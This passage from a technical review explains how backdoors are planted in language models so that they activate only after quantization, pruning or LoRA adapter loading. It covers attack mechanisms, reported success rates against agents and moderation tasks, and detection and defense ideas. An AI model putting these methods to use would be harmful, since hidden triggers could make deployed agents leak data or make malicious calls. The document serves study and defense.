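The attacks on language models described so far are designed to repair the full-precision checkpoint without changing any weight's rounded value. This is hardest when a weight's rounding depends on its neighbors, as in GPTQ. *Widening the Gap*, published by Zhan, Egashira and colleagues in May 2026, avoids this difficulty by making chosen weights round to zero instead of trying to preserve their rounded values.

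### How AWQ and GPTQ round

AWQ and GPTQ both run sample text through the model, but only AWQ uses the results to choose a scale for each channel (the weights that multiply the same input). It enlarges the weights in the most important channels, rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value, and reverses the enlargement when the model runs. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 would normally round to 0.3. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7 and is later halved to 0.35, which cuts the error from 0.04 to 0.01.

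Liu and Yan explain that AWQ rounds each weight independently once the scales are fixed. Every weight therefore still has a rounding interval. In this example, the interval runs from 0.325 to 0.375, half as wide as before. An attacker can use the same method as for data-free formats, provided the user's sample text produces roughly the scales the attacker expected.

GPTQ has no such fixed intervals. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, designed it to minimize the squared change in each layer's output, as the second term of the image-classifier defense EFRAP does. GPTQ fixes the allowed values in advance and then rounds the weights in each row one at a time. After rounding a weight w_q, it changes each weight w_j that it has not yet rounded by

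δ_j = −(w_q − Q(w_q)) · [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq

Here X is the layer's inputs on the sample text, and the matrix H = 2XXᵀ measures how strongly those inputs vary together. GPTQ uses H to adjust other weights to compensate for each rounding error.

Suppose the earlier neuron with two weights of 0.34 always receives two equal inputs. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. The weights now sum to 0.7, close to the original 0.68.

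An older method of this kind chose the rounding order separately for each row of weights, which took too long on large models. Frantar and colleagues found that using the same fixed order for every row worked almost as well and let the rows share most of the computation. They quantized a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on one graphics card, with little loss of accuracy.

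### Why rounding intervals fail on GPTQ

Now suppose that the two weights of 0.34 belong to a malicious model, and the attacker's repair lowers the first one to 0.26. This is still within its interval of 0.25 to 0.35, so it still rounds to 0.3. But GPTQ has rounded the first weight up by 0.04, so it subtracts 0.04 from the second. The second weight, which the attacker did not change, falls to 0.30 and is stored as 0.3 instead of 0.4.

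A real layer has thousands of inputs, so the weights that GPTQ rounds last can receive corrections from thousands of others. The corrections also depend on X, which changes with the user's sample text and with any repair to earlier layers.

Liu and Yan tested their attack on tool-using agents under both methods in a small experiment. They also tested a direct adaptation of the 2024 attack. The last column shows performance on ordinary tasks as a share of the original model's:

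| Method | Attack | Success, full precision | Success, quantized | Utility, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Liu and Yan | 0% | 87% | 78% |
| AWQ | Adapted 2024 attack | 0% | 26% | 40% |
| GPTQ | Liu and Yan | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPTQ | Adapted 2024 attack | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Before the attacker repaired the malicious model, its backdoor survived GPTQ quantization. The repair moved the weights within their intervals, and GPTQ then converted the repaired checkpoint into a different quantized model, which lacked the malicious behavior. This is good evidence for Liu and Yan's explanation, because a method that destroyed backdoors in general would have removed the backdoor from the unrepaired model too.

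The 0% result applies only to this attack and doesn't show that GPTQ is safe in general, since the error-based intervals in *Mind the Gap* produced a GPTQ model that often wrote insecure code. Liu and Yan suggest that intervals designed around GPTQ's corrections might also make their attack work against GPTQ, but leave this to future work.

### Making weights round to zero

The attack in *Widening the Gap* relies on how one large weight affects the rounding of all the others in its block. Take a block with weights of 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, in the 4-bit scheme that uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The step is 0.7/7, or 0.1, so all four weights keep their values. If the attacker adds a weight of 14, the step becomes 14/7, or 2. The weight of 14 keeps its value, but any weight smaller than 1 in absolute value now rounds to zero, including the original four.

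The attacker chooses which weights quantization will remove. According to *ReQOR*, those weights suppress a malicious behavior at full precision that the rest of the model has learned. The behavior appears once quantization removes them.

This attack tolerates much larger shifts in the weights than the interval attacks do. A weight of 0.3 could move anywhere between −1 and 1 and still round to zero, whereas in the original block it had to stay within an interval only 0.1 wide to keep rounding to 0.3. In *ReQOR*'s tests, random noise that stopped most interval attacks left this one largely intact.

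More careful rounding does not solve the problem, because rounding the small weights to zero usually gives the lowest error by the quantizer's own measure. In the example, a step of 2 gives a total squared error of 0.78. A step of 0.1 would preserve the four small weights but reduce the 14 to 0.7, for a squared error of about 177. A method that searches for the step with the lowest error, as GGUF k-quants do, would still choose the large one.

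GPTQ's corrections can't restore the lost weights either. If the inputs are unrelated, GPTQ carries no error over to later weights, and all four weights become zero. If the inputs are always equal, the errors accumulate from one weight to the next. The last weight rises from 0.7 to 1.2 and rounds to 2, so the block keeps a rough version of the four weights' sum. In a real layer the inputs are only partly related, and a single coarse value can't reproduce the effect of four separate weights.

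LLM.int8() handles unusually large values separately, but this does not necessarily protect it from the attack. It checks for them in a layer's inputs, and a planted weight can be very large while the input it multiplies is ordinary.

*Widening the Gap* reports high success rates in three attack scenarios, against methods that include AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants, a family of GGUF types aimed mainly at low bit widths. It describes the attack as the first to work consistently on such a broad range of advanced methods. Interval attacks, by contrast, can fail even when the model is converted to a data-free format other than the one they target, and not only on translation models. Dardini and colleagues also prepared two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to favor right-wing content after conversion to INT8. On a scale where values above 1 indicate a lean to the right, the models scored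 1.29 and 1.21 in INT8 but lost the intended slant in NF4, where they scored 0.88 and 0.93.

### An independent test

*ReQOR* reproduced the outlier attack with the code its inventors released. Its tests covered three combinations of model and behavior, each in three data-free formats, with 150 prompts per test. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Behavior | Full precision | INT8 | NF4 | FP4 |
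|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Brand name | 0% | 96.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal | 0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% |

The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 68.17% after quantization, compared with 0% before. This average covers only the eight configurations in which the attack succeeded. Including the ninth, Qwen2.5-3B in FP4, where the brand name never appeared, lowers it to 60.6%. The exclusion is reasonable in a paper about defenses, since there was no attack to defend against, but the lower figure better describes how reliable the attack was. The attack worked in FP4 on both other models, so the format itself does not explain the failure.

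Adversarial contrastive learning was stronger than the outlier attack in these tests. On Llama-3.2-3B, the outlier attack made the quantized models refuse 54% of harmless requests on average across the three formats, compared with 12.7% for the 2024 interval attack and 95.1% for adversarial contrastive learning. In the brand-name test on Qwen2.5-3B, the averages were 56.9% for the outlier attack, 22.0% for the 2024 attack and 76.4% for adversarial contrastive learning. The outlier attack's main advantage is therefore the range of formats it works on.

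The attack was hard to detect with ordinary tests. None of the three full-precision checkpoints showed the malicious behavior on any test prompt. At full precision, the attacked Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.9% on MMLU, compared with 62.3% for the original model. In NF4, the attacked model scored 58.4% and the original 59.8%.

These results confirm that planted outliers can activate a backdoor, but only in formats that earlier attacks could already target. *ReQOR* did not test AWQ, GPTQ or I-quants. The attack plausibly works on those methods because its mechanism is general, but *Widening the Gap* is still the only evidence that it does.

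### Whether planted outliers stand out

Interval attacks barely change the overall distribution of weights. Liu and Yan compared their attacked checkpoints with clean ones on several statistics, including kurtosis, which rises when a few values lie far from the rest. Kurtosis was 3.50 in the clean model and 3.49 in the attacked one. Their attack moves weights only slightly, so this result is weak evidence about an attack that needs very large weights.

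The outlier attack should be easier to detect, because a planted weight must be much larger than its neighbors to make them round to zero. It has to be more than 14 times as large in the 4-bit scheme above, and more than 254 times as large in an 8-bit scheme with whole numbers up to 127.

A defender scanning for outliers should calculate kurtosis separately for each layer, or better still each block, because a single outlier may barely change the figure for a whole model. Suppose a layer has 16 million weights that follow a bell curve, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A single weight 100 standard deviations from the average would raise it to about 9. The same outlier would raise the kurtosis of a model with seven billion weights by only about 0.01.

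Some other checks could miss the attack. Liu and Yan also measured relative quantization error, the size of the rounding errors compared with the size of the weights, and found 9.4% in both the clean and the attacked model. In the block with the weight of 14, the relative error is only about 6% even though four of the five weights are rounded to zero, because the large weight dominates the calculation.

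It is harder to predict how many false alarms a scan would raise, since ordinary language models have outliers too. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) found "massive" activations in every model they examined, from the old and small GPT-2 to recent Llama and Qwen models. They define massive activations as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the median. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest averaged about 9,000 in absolute value.

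These are values that pass through the network while it runs, not stored weights, so they don't show that weights as extreme as the planted ones are common. But Raman and colleagues report that certain channels in the weight matrices help produce activation outliers. They also describe SmoothQuant, which makes activations easier to quantize by shifting the difficulty onto the weights. A checkpoint prepared this way could contain unusually large weights for an innocent reason.

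A defender also cannot safely delete every outlier, because some are essential to the model and size alone does not identify which ones. When Raman and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama-3.1-8B to zero at one point in the network, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.9 to about 21,600. Doing the same one step earlier raised it only to 7.1.

A trusted copy of the original model would make the search much easier. Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base, and ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a defender who subtracts the base model's weights should see any planted outliers clearly. This comparison is much less useful against Liu and Yan's attack, whose changes they describe as indistinguishable from those of harmless fine-tuning.

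Someone who has only a finished 4-bit file can count the blocks in which one weight has the largest allowed value and nearly all the others are zero. Doing the same for clean models in the same format would show how unusual such blocks are.

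## Tool-using agents and add-on adapters

The language models attacked so far wrote text, which usually has to reach a person before it does harm. An agent can also write tool calls, each giving a tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding program runs them, often before anyone has seen them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes systems that let a model return several calls in one step and run them all, so a malicious call can run alongside the one the user wanted.

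Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that a malicious call with just one command to download and run a script can give an attacker the agent's own access to files, passwords and keys.

Two studies from late 2026 applied quantization-conditioned backdoors to tool-using agents and add-on adapters. AgentQ (Liu and Yan, September) requires the user to download a malicious model, but QHijack-LoRA (Li and colleagues, November) works even when the model itself has not been tampered with.

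### Why the 2024 method broke tool calling

Liu and Yan first applied Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack unchanged to Qwen3.5-4B. The backdoor had no effect at full precision and succeeded 93–100% of the time after quantization, but it damaged the model's tool calls. On ordinary requests that needed one call, the NF4-quantized version wrote an average of 4.9 calls and produced exactly the right call only 31% as often as the original model.

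Liu and Yan expect the agent's software to reject such output, though some agents accept several calls at once.

The damage to tool calling came from the first stage, in which the attacker tunes the model to misbehave. Training the model to preserve its tool calls during the repair stage did not help, because that stage is designed to leave the quantized model unchanged. AgentQ limits the malicious tuning to roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, which spares the later layers that help format the calls. The quantized model kept about 93% of the original model's performance at choosing tools, compared with 69% when similar tuning covered every layer.

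Some damage remained in NF4, where the AgentQ version of Qwen3.5-4B wrote too many calls on 22% of ordinary requests and produced exactly the right call 73% as often as the original.

### AgentQ's results on six models

Liu and Yan trained each model to respond to three input triggers:

- In *tool selection*, a fixed phrase in the request makes the agent call a diagnostic tool of the attacker's choosing.
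- In *argument injection*, a phrase containing an identifier makes the agent copy that identifier into an otherwise correct call.
- In *advertising*, a request that mentions Expedia or United makes the agent recommend that company. The result here is text, not a tool call.

At full precision, the attack success rate was 0% for all six models and all three behaviors. The table shows the rate after quantization, in whichever of three formats the attack worked best:

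| Model | Tool selection | Argument injection | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 98% (FP4) | 100% (FP4) | 76% (NF4) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% (INT8) | 100% (NF4) | 89% (FP4) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% (INT8) | 100% (FP4) | 100% (NF4) |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 82% (INT8) | 97% (INT8) | 100% (NF4) |
| Hammer2.1-3B | 100% (FP4) | 100% (INT8) | 100% (NF4) |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 92% (NF4) | 87% (FP4) | 79% (NF4) |

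These are worst-case figures for the user. The main results leave out the other two formats in each case, so a user who picked a format at random would face a lower risk, but how much lower is unknown.

The figures are also somewhat imprecise. In another experiment, the tool-selection attack on Hammer2.1-1.5B succeeded 90% of the time in NF4, higher than the 82% listed for its supposed worst format. For Qwen3.5-4B, the corresponding figures are 100% and 94%. The advertising test set contained only 18 requests with a trigger.

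The quantized models mostly kept their ordinary performance. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the quantized model kept at least 80% of the original's score on the task, and the lowest figure was 71%. The models had at most nine billion weights, and all the formats were data-free, apart from those in the small AWQ and GPTQ test described earlier.

### How much the trigger matters

Agents read material that their users didn't write, and an attacker can use it to deliver the trigger. Liu and Yan placed the trigger in a tool's output instead of in the user's request. The quantized Qwen3.5-9B made the malicious call in all 30 trials with the trigger present and never when the tool's output was clean. The full-precision version never made the call. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied private account data into an outgoing transaction in all 20 trials for each secret tested.

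The backdoor may sometimes activate without the trigger. In the main tests, no quantized model called the attacker's diagnostic tool on requests without the trigger, but those requests did not list it among the available tools. Liu and Yan then tested the 9B model in a more realistic setup, with a fixed list of four tools that included the diagnostic tool, and asked for a simple investment calculation. The request contained no trigger, but the NF4 version made the correct call and then called the attacker's tool nine times. The full-precision version made only the correct call.

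A web search with a clean result also set off the malicious calls in the NF4 model. Liu and Yan do not explain why a clean tool output never set them off in their other test. They ran each prompt ten times with randomness turned off, so ten identical outcomes are closer to one observation than to ten. If clean results typically set off the calls, the attacker doesn't need to deliver a trigger, but any ordinary test of the quantized agent with its real list of tools would show the extra calls.

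In the same experiment, when the request contained the trigger, the full-precision agent did not call the attacker's tool, but its output ended abnormally in all ten runs. An auditor who happened to know the trigger could have noticed that something was wrong.

The attacker also has to know the name of a tool the victim's agent can use. Liu and Yan consider this a mild requirement because many companies give their agents standard tools for logging and diagnostics.

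### Which output controls helped

Agent developers already use software that checks or restricts tool calls. Liu and Yan tested two such controls on Qwen3.5-4B in NF4:

| Control | Tool selection | Argument injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Forcing the output to fit the declared format | 0% | 100% |
| Retrying up to three times after a malformed call | 100% | 100% |

Forcing the format stopped the tool-selection attack. Liu and Yan attribute this to the malicious call being an extra one added after the correct one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because forcing the format worked equally well when it allowed several calls. It did nothing against argument injection, where the attacker's identifier sits inside a valid call to the right tool. Retrying had no effect on either attack, because a successful malicious call is not malformed.

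These tests used the direct transfer of the 2024 method, not AgentQ. The argument-injection result should also hold for AgentQ, because a format check can't detect a well-formed value that the user didn't want. The tool-selection result is less certain, because the model in the test was already writing abnormal output. Zeng and colleagues recommend precautions that don't depend on the form of the call, such as denying the agent access to passwords and requiring approval before it runs commands or sends data.

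### A malicious adapter on an honest model

A user can avoid AgentQ by downloading models only from trusted developers. QHijack-LoRA gets around this precaution by hiding the backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behavior. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves each of the base model's weight matrices W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, a layer then computes

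Wx + BAx

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter whose thin matrices are 16 wide stores about 131,000 numbers, while the layer's weight matrix W holds 16.8 million.

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Lelle (2026) writes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that users often deploy them after only a quick check. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no institutional review of what people share. People routinely use adapters with quantized models. Hugging Face's official documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* suggests loading large base models in 8 or 4 bits when attaching an adapter.

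Attackers could already put ordinary backdoors in adapters. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned training examples to make an adapter for detecting malicious prompts pass every malicious prompt that began with a trigger phrase. But that backdoor is active at full precision. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a clean base model and an untrusted adapter. It found that five kinds of ordinary backdoor altered how a model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it did not test adapters whose backdoors activate only after quantization.

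### Using the base model's own rounding error

Unlike the earlier attackers, the QHijack-LoRA attacker cannot change the base model's weights. Instead, the adapter responds to the error that honest quantization introduces. If E = Q(W) − W is the difference between the quantized weights and the original ones, a layer of the quantized model computes

(W + E)x + BAx

At full precision, E is zero. Anyone can download the base model, so the attacker can run the common quantization methods on it and calculate E for each. The attacker then trains a single adapter to answer correctly without E, but to give wrong answers to the targeted inputs, and only those, when E is present.

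Quantizing the base doesn't change the adapter's contribution to a layer, BAx, for a given input. But E slightly changes the layer's output, so later layers receive different inputs, and the adapter can learn to amplify the difference. Li and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to the attacker's answer and to the correct one. In their function-calling task, the malicious adapter moved the scores toward the attacker's answer at full precision, but not far enough to change the decision. NF4 quantization then moved them far enough to change it. With a benign adapter, quantization barely moved the scores.

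Fitting an adapter to a base model's rounding error also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face's *Quantization* guide describes LoftQ, a method that sets an adapter's initial weights to offset that error and improve the quantized model.

### Results on three tasks

Li and colleagues started from published, honest adapters for three tasks. None of the attacks uses a trigger phrase, since each targets a category of input:

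- In *moderation*, on Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter labels unsafe requests about a restricted subject as safe.
- In *financial sentiment*, on Mistral-7B, it labels negative text as neutral.
- In *function calling*, on Qwen3-4B, it replaces one chosen function with another.

In the moderation task, wrong "safe" verdicts on the targeted requests rose from 7.33% at full precision to 70.67% in NF4. With the honest adapter, they rose only from 7.33% to 7.67%. The table gives attack success rates for all five methods used in training, each at 4 bits. "Plain" means rounding to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values.

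| Task | Adapter | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | Plain | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Honest | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Moderation | Malicious | 7.3% | 70.7% | 91.7% | 72.7% | 94.0% | 47.7% |
| Sentiment | Honest | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Sentiment | Malicious | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Function calling | Honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
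| Function calling | Malicious | 0% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 96.8% |

The malicious adapter succeeded 48–100% of the time after quantization. GPTQ's corrections broke the repair stage of AgentQ but gave little protection here, because this attacker doesn't have to preserve any particular rounding of the base model.

The adapter had to be trained on several quantization methods to work reliably across them. One trained only against NF4 succeeded at least 92% of the time in NF4 but no more than 43% with any of the other four methods. Li and colleagues also randomly varied the rounding errors during training so that the adapter would not depend on their exact pattern.

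### When the attacker guesses the settings wrong

Li and colleagues also tested nine configurations that they had left out of training, three each for plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ. They changed how many weights share a scale in plain rounding, and they changed the sample text for the other two. The attack success rates were:

| Task | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 24.7% | 56.6% | 94.3% |
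| Sentiment | 39.0% | 74.8% | 99.7% |
| Function calling | 32.8% | 76.4% | 96.0% |

Most of the high figures come from AWQ. Changing its sample text barely altered the rounding error, and the attack's success rate dropped by at most about seven points. With GPTQ, the success rate fell as low as 24.7% for the moderation attack and 32.8% for the function-calling attack. Even the lowest rates are far above the honest adapter's, so a user can't rely on an unusual setting for protection.

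The attack also worked on quantization methods that Li and colleagues had not trained it against. It succeeded 44–55% of the time with GGUF's Q4_K_M format, 44–78% with HQQ and 40% with AutoRound, another 4-bit method. The researchers did not report every task for each method. With the 8-bit format LLM.int8(), the attack succeeded only 12–16% of the time, probably because 8-bit rounding leaves much smaller errors for the adapter to respond to.

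Some users merge an adapter into the base model before quantizing, which changes the rounding error because the software then rounds the combined weights, W + BA. Under AWQ, merging cut the success rate of the function-calling attack from 92.8% to 1.6%. Under plain rounding, the same attack still worked 98.4% of the time.

### Side effects on other inputs

The backdoor was least selective in the function-calling task under plain rounding. The malicious adapter chose the attacker's function for 14% of requests that should have gone to other functions, compared with 0.4% for the honest adapter. Its F1 score on ordinary requests, which accounts for both missed and mistaken choices, was 84.9%, versus 98.8% for the honest adapter. A user who tested the quantized model on ordinary requests would probably notice the drop. With the other four methods, the malicious adapter chose the attacker's function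 for at most 6% of requests that should have gone to other functions.

In other cases, the malicious adapter scored higher than the honest one on the same test. Under plain rounding, it scored 87.7% on ordinary financial texts, compared with 79.2% for the honest adapter. In the moderation task, it scored higher at full precision and with all five methods, perhaps because it had received extra training on the task. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which adapter to trust. Li and colleagues instead propose a paired audit that checks each category of input separately, before and after quantization.

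## Backdoors activated by pruning or low-rank compression

Researchers studied pruning as a way to remove backdoors before anyone used it to activate them. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built on the finding that the neurons a backdoored classifier uses to recognize the trigger are often idle on clean inputs. A defender can run clean inputs through the network, rank the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average output, and remove the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Pruning that lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recognizer, from 77% to 13% in a spoken-digit recognizer, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

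The same paper describes how an attacker can get around the pruning defense. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the smaller network that remains, and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face recognizer, pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23% by the time it disabled the backdoor.

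Liu and colleagues recommend pruning the network and then fine-tuning it on clean data. Fine-tuning alone leaves idle neurons almost unchanged, because training adjusts only the neurons that clean inputs activate. But if the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons to escape pruning, fine-tuning can alter it. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 0–2% on faces and speech for both versions of the attack. On traffic signs the rate was still 29–37%, though any wrong answer counted as a success there.

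Pruning is a less dependable remedy for language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 models with ordinary backdoors and pruned them by five methods. One backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, a main component of language models, cut its average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers, another main component, cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to 43–45%, about three-quarters of their original level, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor degrades faster than general ability. The difference is smaller after accounting for guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Above that baseline, the models kept a little under 60% of their ability, while the backdoor kept between a third and a half of its success rate.

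Another backdoor, which made models answer in a strongly negative tone, weakened only about as fast as general ability. But when the researchers removed 90% of the model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to 61–81% while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. A language model scored the tone and may have misclassified incoherent text, so the increase is weak evidence that the backdoor became stronger.

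### Image classifiers that turn malicious when pruned

In 2021, Tian and colleagues made pruning the condition that activates a backdoor. They train a network f together with a compressed copy f̂, which the software recreates at every training step, and minimize

(1 − β) · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(x_t), y) + α · [ (1 − γ) · L(f̂(x), y) + γ · L(f̂(x_t), y_t) ]

As before, x_t is an image with the trigger, y is the correct label and y_t is the attacker's class. The constants α, β and γ balance the terms. Unlike the objective in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, this one includes a term that keeps the compressed network accurate on ordinary images. In the version reported here, the attacker also trains the uncompressed network to imitate a clean one, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

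Pruning is harder to predict than rounding to 8 bits. The user chooses what share of the network to remove, and an automatic tool then searches for the best share to take from each layer. The attacker runs the same tool on a clean network and trains against the layer-by-layer rates it chooses. The table shows average attack success rates over five runs, each with a different target class:

| Dataset | Network | 8-bit quantization | 30% pruning |
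|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs | MobileNet | 73.9% | 99.2% |

Before compression, the trigger lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The runs behind the lower quantization averages varied widely. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 37 points, which suggests that at least one of the five attempts largely failed. The attack's success after quantization also depended somewhat on the images the user supplied to set the range of the network's intermediate values. With unrelated pictures of house numbers, success rates ranged from 57% to 99%.

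A backdoor prepared for 30% pruning often weakened quickly when the user chose another rate. To cover a range from 30% to 50%, Tian and colleagues trained against three pruned copies at each step, one at each end of the range and one at a random rate between them. The backdoor then succeeded more than 89% of the time across the range, except on one traffic-sign network, where its success rate fell to 65% at 30% pruning. It often worked outside the range too.

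The detector MNTD is trained on thousands of example networks to distinguish backdoored ones from clean ones. When the attacker skipped the imitation step, MNTD rated most of the backdoored traffic-sign networks as less suspicious than clean ones. Tian and colleagues found that it also gave low scores to harmless networks trained to tolerate compression, so the low scores apparently resulted from that training rather than the backdoor.

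### How pruning tools choose weights

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, extended pruning attacks to chat models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They targeted three methods available to users of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Each method gives every weight w a score and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero:

- Magnitude pruning uses the weight's absolute value, |w|, and compares weights across a whole layer.
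- Wanda uses |w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input that w multiplies, measured on sample text. It compares weights within each row.
- SparseGPT uses w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj, where X holds the layer's inputs on the sample text, j is the weight's column and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It works through blocks of columns and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors.

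Suppose a weight of 0.2 multiplies inputs of size 10 and a weight of 0.5 multiplies inputs of size 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight first, but Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first because its score is 0.5 and the other weight's is 2.

The three methods still agree on most weights. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and λ is negligible, SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's, so both produce the same ranking. The attacker can therefore use Wanda scores alone to predict which weights all three methods will prune. Neither the user's choice of sample text nor the attack's own training has much effect on which weights score lowest.

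### Two contributions that cancel

The attacker first fine-tunes only the highest-scoring half of the weights to teach the model the malicious behavior. The attacker then freezes those weights and fine-tunes only the lowest-scoring 5%, or 1% for some behaviors, until the unpruned model behaves well again. In both stages, a penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. Pruning removes the low-scoring weights that suppressed the malicious behavior and leaves most of the weights that produce it.

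Suppose a neuron has seven inputs, all equal to 1, with one weight of 0.6 and six of −0.1. The model complies with a harmful request if the neuron's output exceeds 0.5. The weights sum to 0, so the model refuses. Pruning every weight smaller than 0.3 in absolute value removes the six small weights, which raises the output to 0.6, and the model complies. Magnitude and Wanda pruning both score weights one at a time, so their scores don't account for the combined effect of removing all six. Removing any one of them would not have changed the model's answer.

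The attacker uses so few compensating weights so that pruning will undo the repair. Even a user who prunes only 20% of the model should remove nearly all of them. In most tests the tools removed more than 99%, and the share never fell below 91%. The attacker must still change enough weights for the repair to work, and that number varied by task. Changing 1% of the weights was generally enough to make a model refuse harmful requests again, perhaps because the original model could already do so. Making a model stop refusing harmless requests took at least 5%.

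### Results on language models

Egashira and colleagues used three behaviors also used in the quantization attacks: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and mentioning McDonald's. The table gives the range of attack success rates across five models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). In 2:4 pruning, the tool removes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster.

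| Pruning | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9.3% | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89.3–95.7% | 92.7–97.0% | 61.5–94.3% |
| Wanda, 20% | 87.3–96.3% | 91.1–95.2% | 27.3–75.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0% | 95.5–98.4% | 96.6–99.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–79.7% | 63.2–98.8% | 62.5–96.1% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7% | 25.1–78.8% | 1.7–24.9% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3% | 44.6–98.7% | 9.4–62.1% |
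| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7% | 18.7–57.7% | 4.7–34.7% |

The attack worked well with magnitude pruning and Wanda but was much less reliable with SparseGPT. With SparseGPT, its success rate exceeded 90% in only 2 of 45 combinations of model, behavior and setting, although the paper's introduction describes success rates above 90% with all three methods.

The difference is more likely due to SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights than to a failure to predict which weights it would remove. In Mistral-7B with the brand-name attack, SparseGPT and Wanda at 20% both removed more than 99% of the compensating weights, yet the success rate was 1.7% with SparseGPT and 48.2% with Wanda. In the example above, SparseGPT could respond to the loss of the six small weights by lowering the large one from 0.6 toward 0, which would restore the original output.

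Some of the harmful compliance in the table comes from pruning itself, which also weakens refusals in unattacked models. The attack added little or nothing to the compliance of Llama and Mistral after 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT. The attacked Llama complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, and an unattacked copy pruned the same way complied with 18.7%. The attacked Mistral complied with 55.7%, and its unattacked pruned copy with 62.3%.

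Before pruning, the attacked models looked normal or better than normal. The original Mistral complied with 43.7% of harmful requests and the attacked checkpoint with 6.7%, so the compromised version would have scored better on a safety test. On the three models that the paper emphasizes (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), average benchmark scores changed by less than 3 points.

It is less clear how much users would prune in practice. Pruning 20% barely affected ordinary performance. At 50%, the usual target in research, Wanda lowered the unattacked Llama's average benchmark score from 67.3% to 44.8%, and 2:4 pruning lowered it to 22.1%. Many users would reject a model this degraded, but the attack worked even at 20%, so it does not depend on users accepting a poor model.

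Results were similar for larger models. With the attack settings unchanged, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 87–91% of harmful requests after magnitude pruning or Wanda, but only 18–41% after SparseGPT.

### Defenses against the pruning attack

Sample text that demonstrates the right behavior can stop the attack under SparseGPT. Egashira and colleagues replaced the usual encyclopedia text with harmful requests and refusals. At 50% pruning, harmful compliance fell from 36–89% to 0.1–3.7% in three models, while benchmark scores dropped by 3 to 4 points. The same change had almost no effect under Wanda, where compliance stayed at 87–93%. Wanda uses the text only to choose which weights to remove, whereas SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights.

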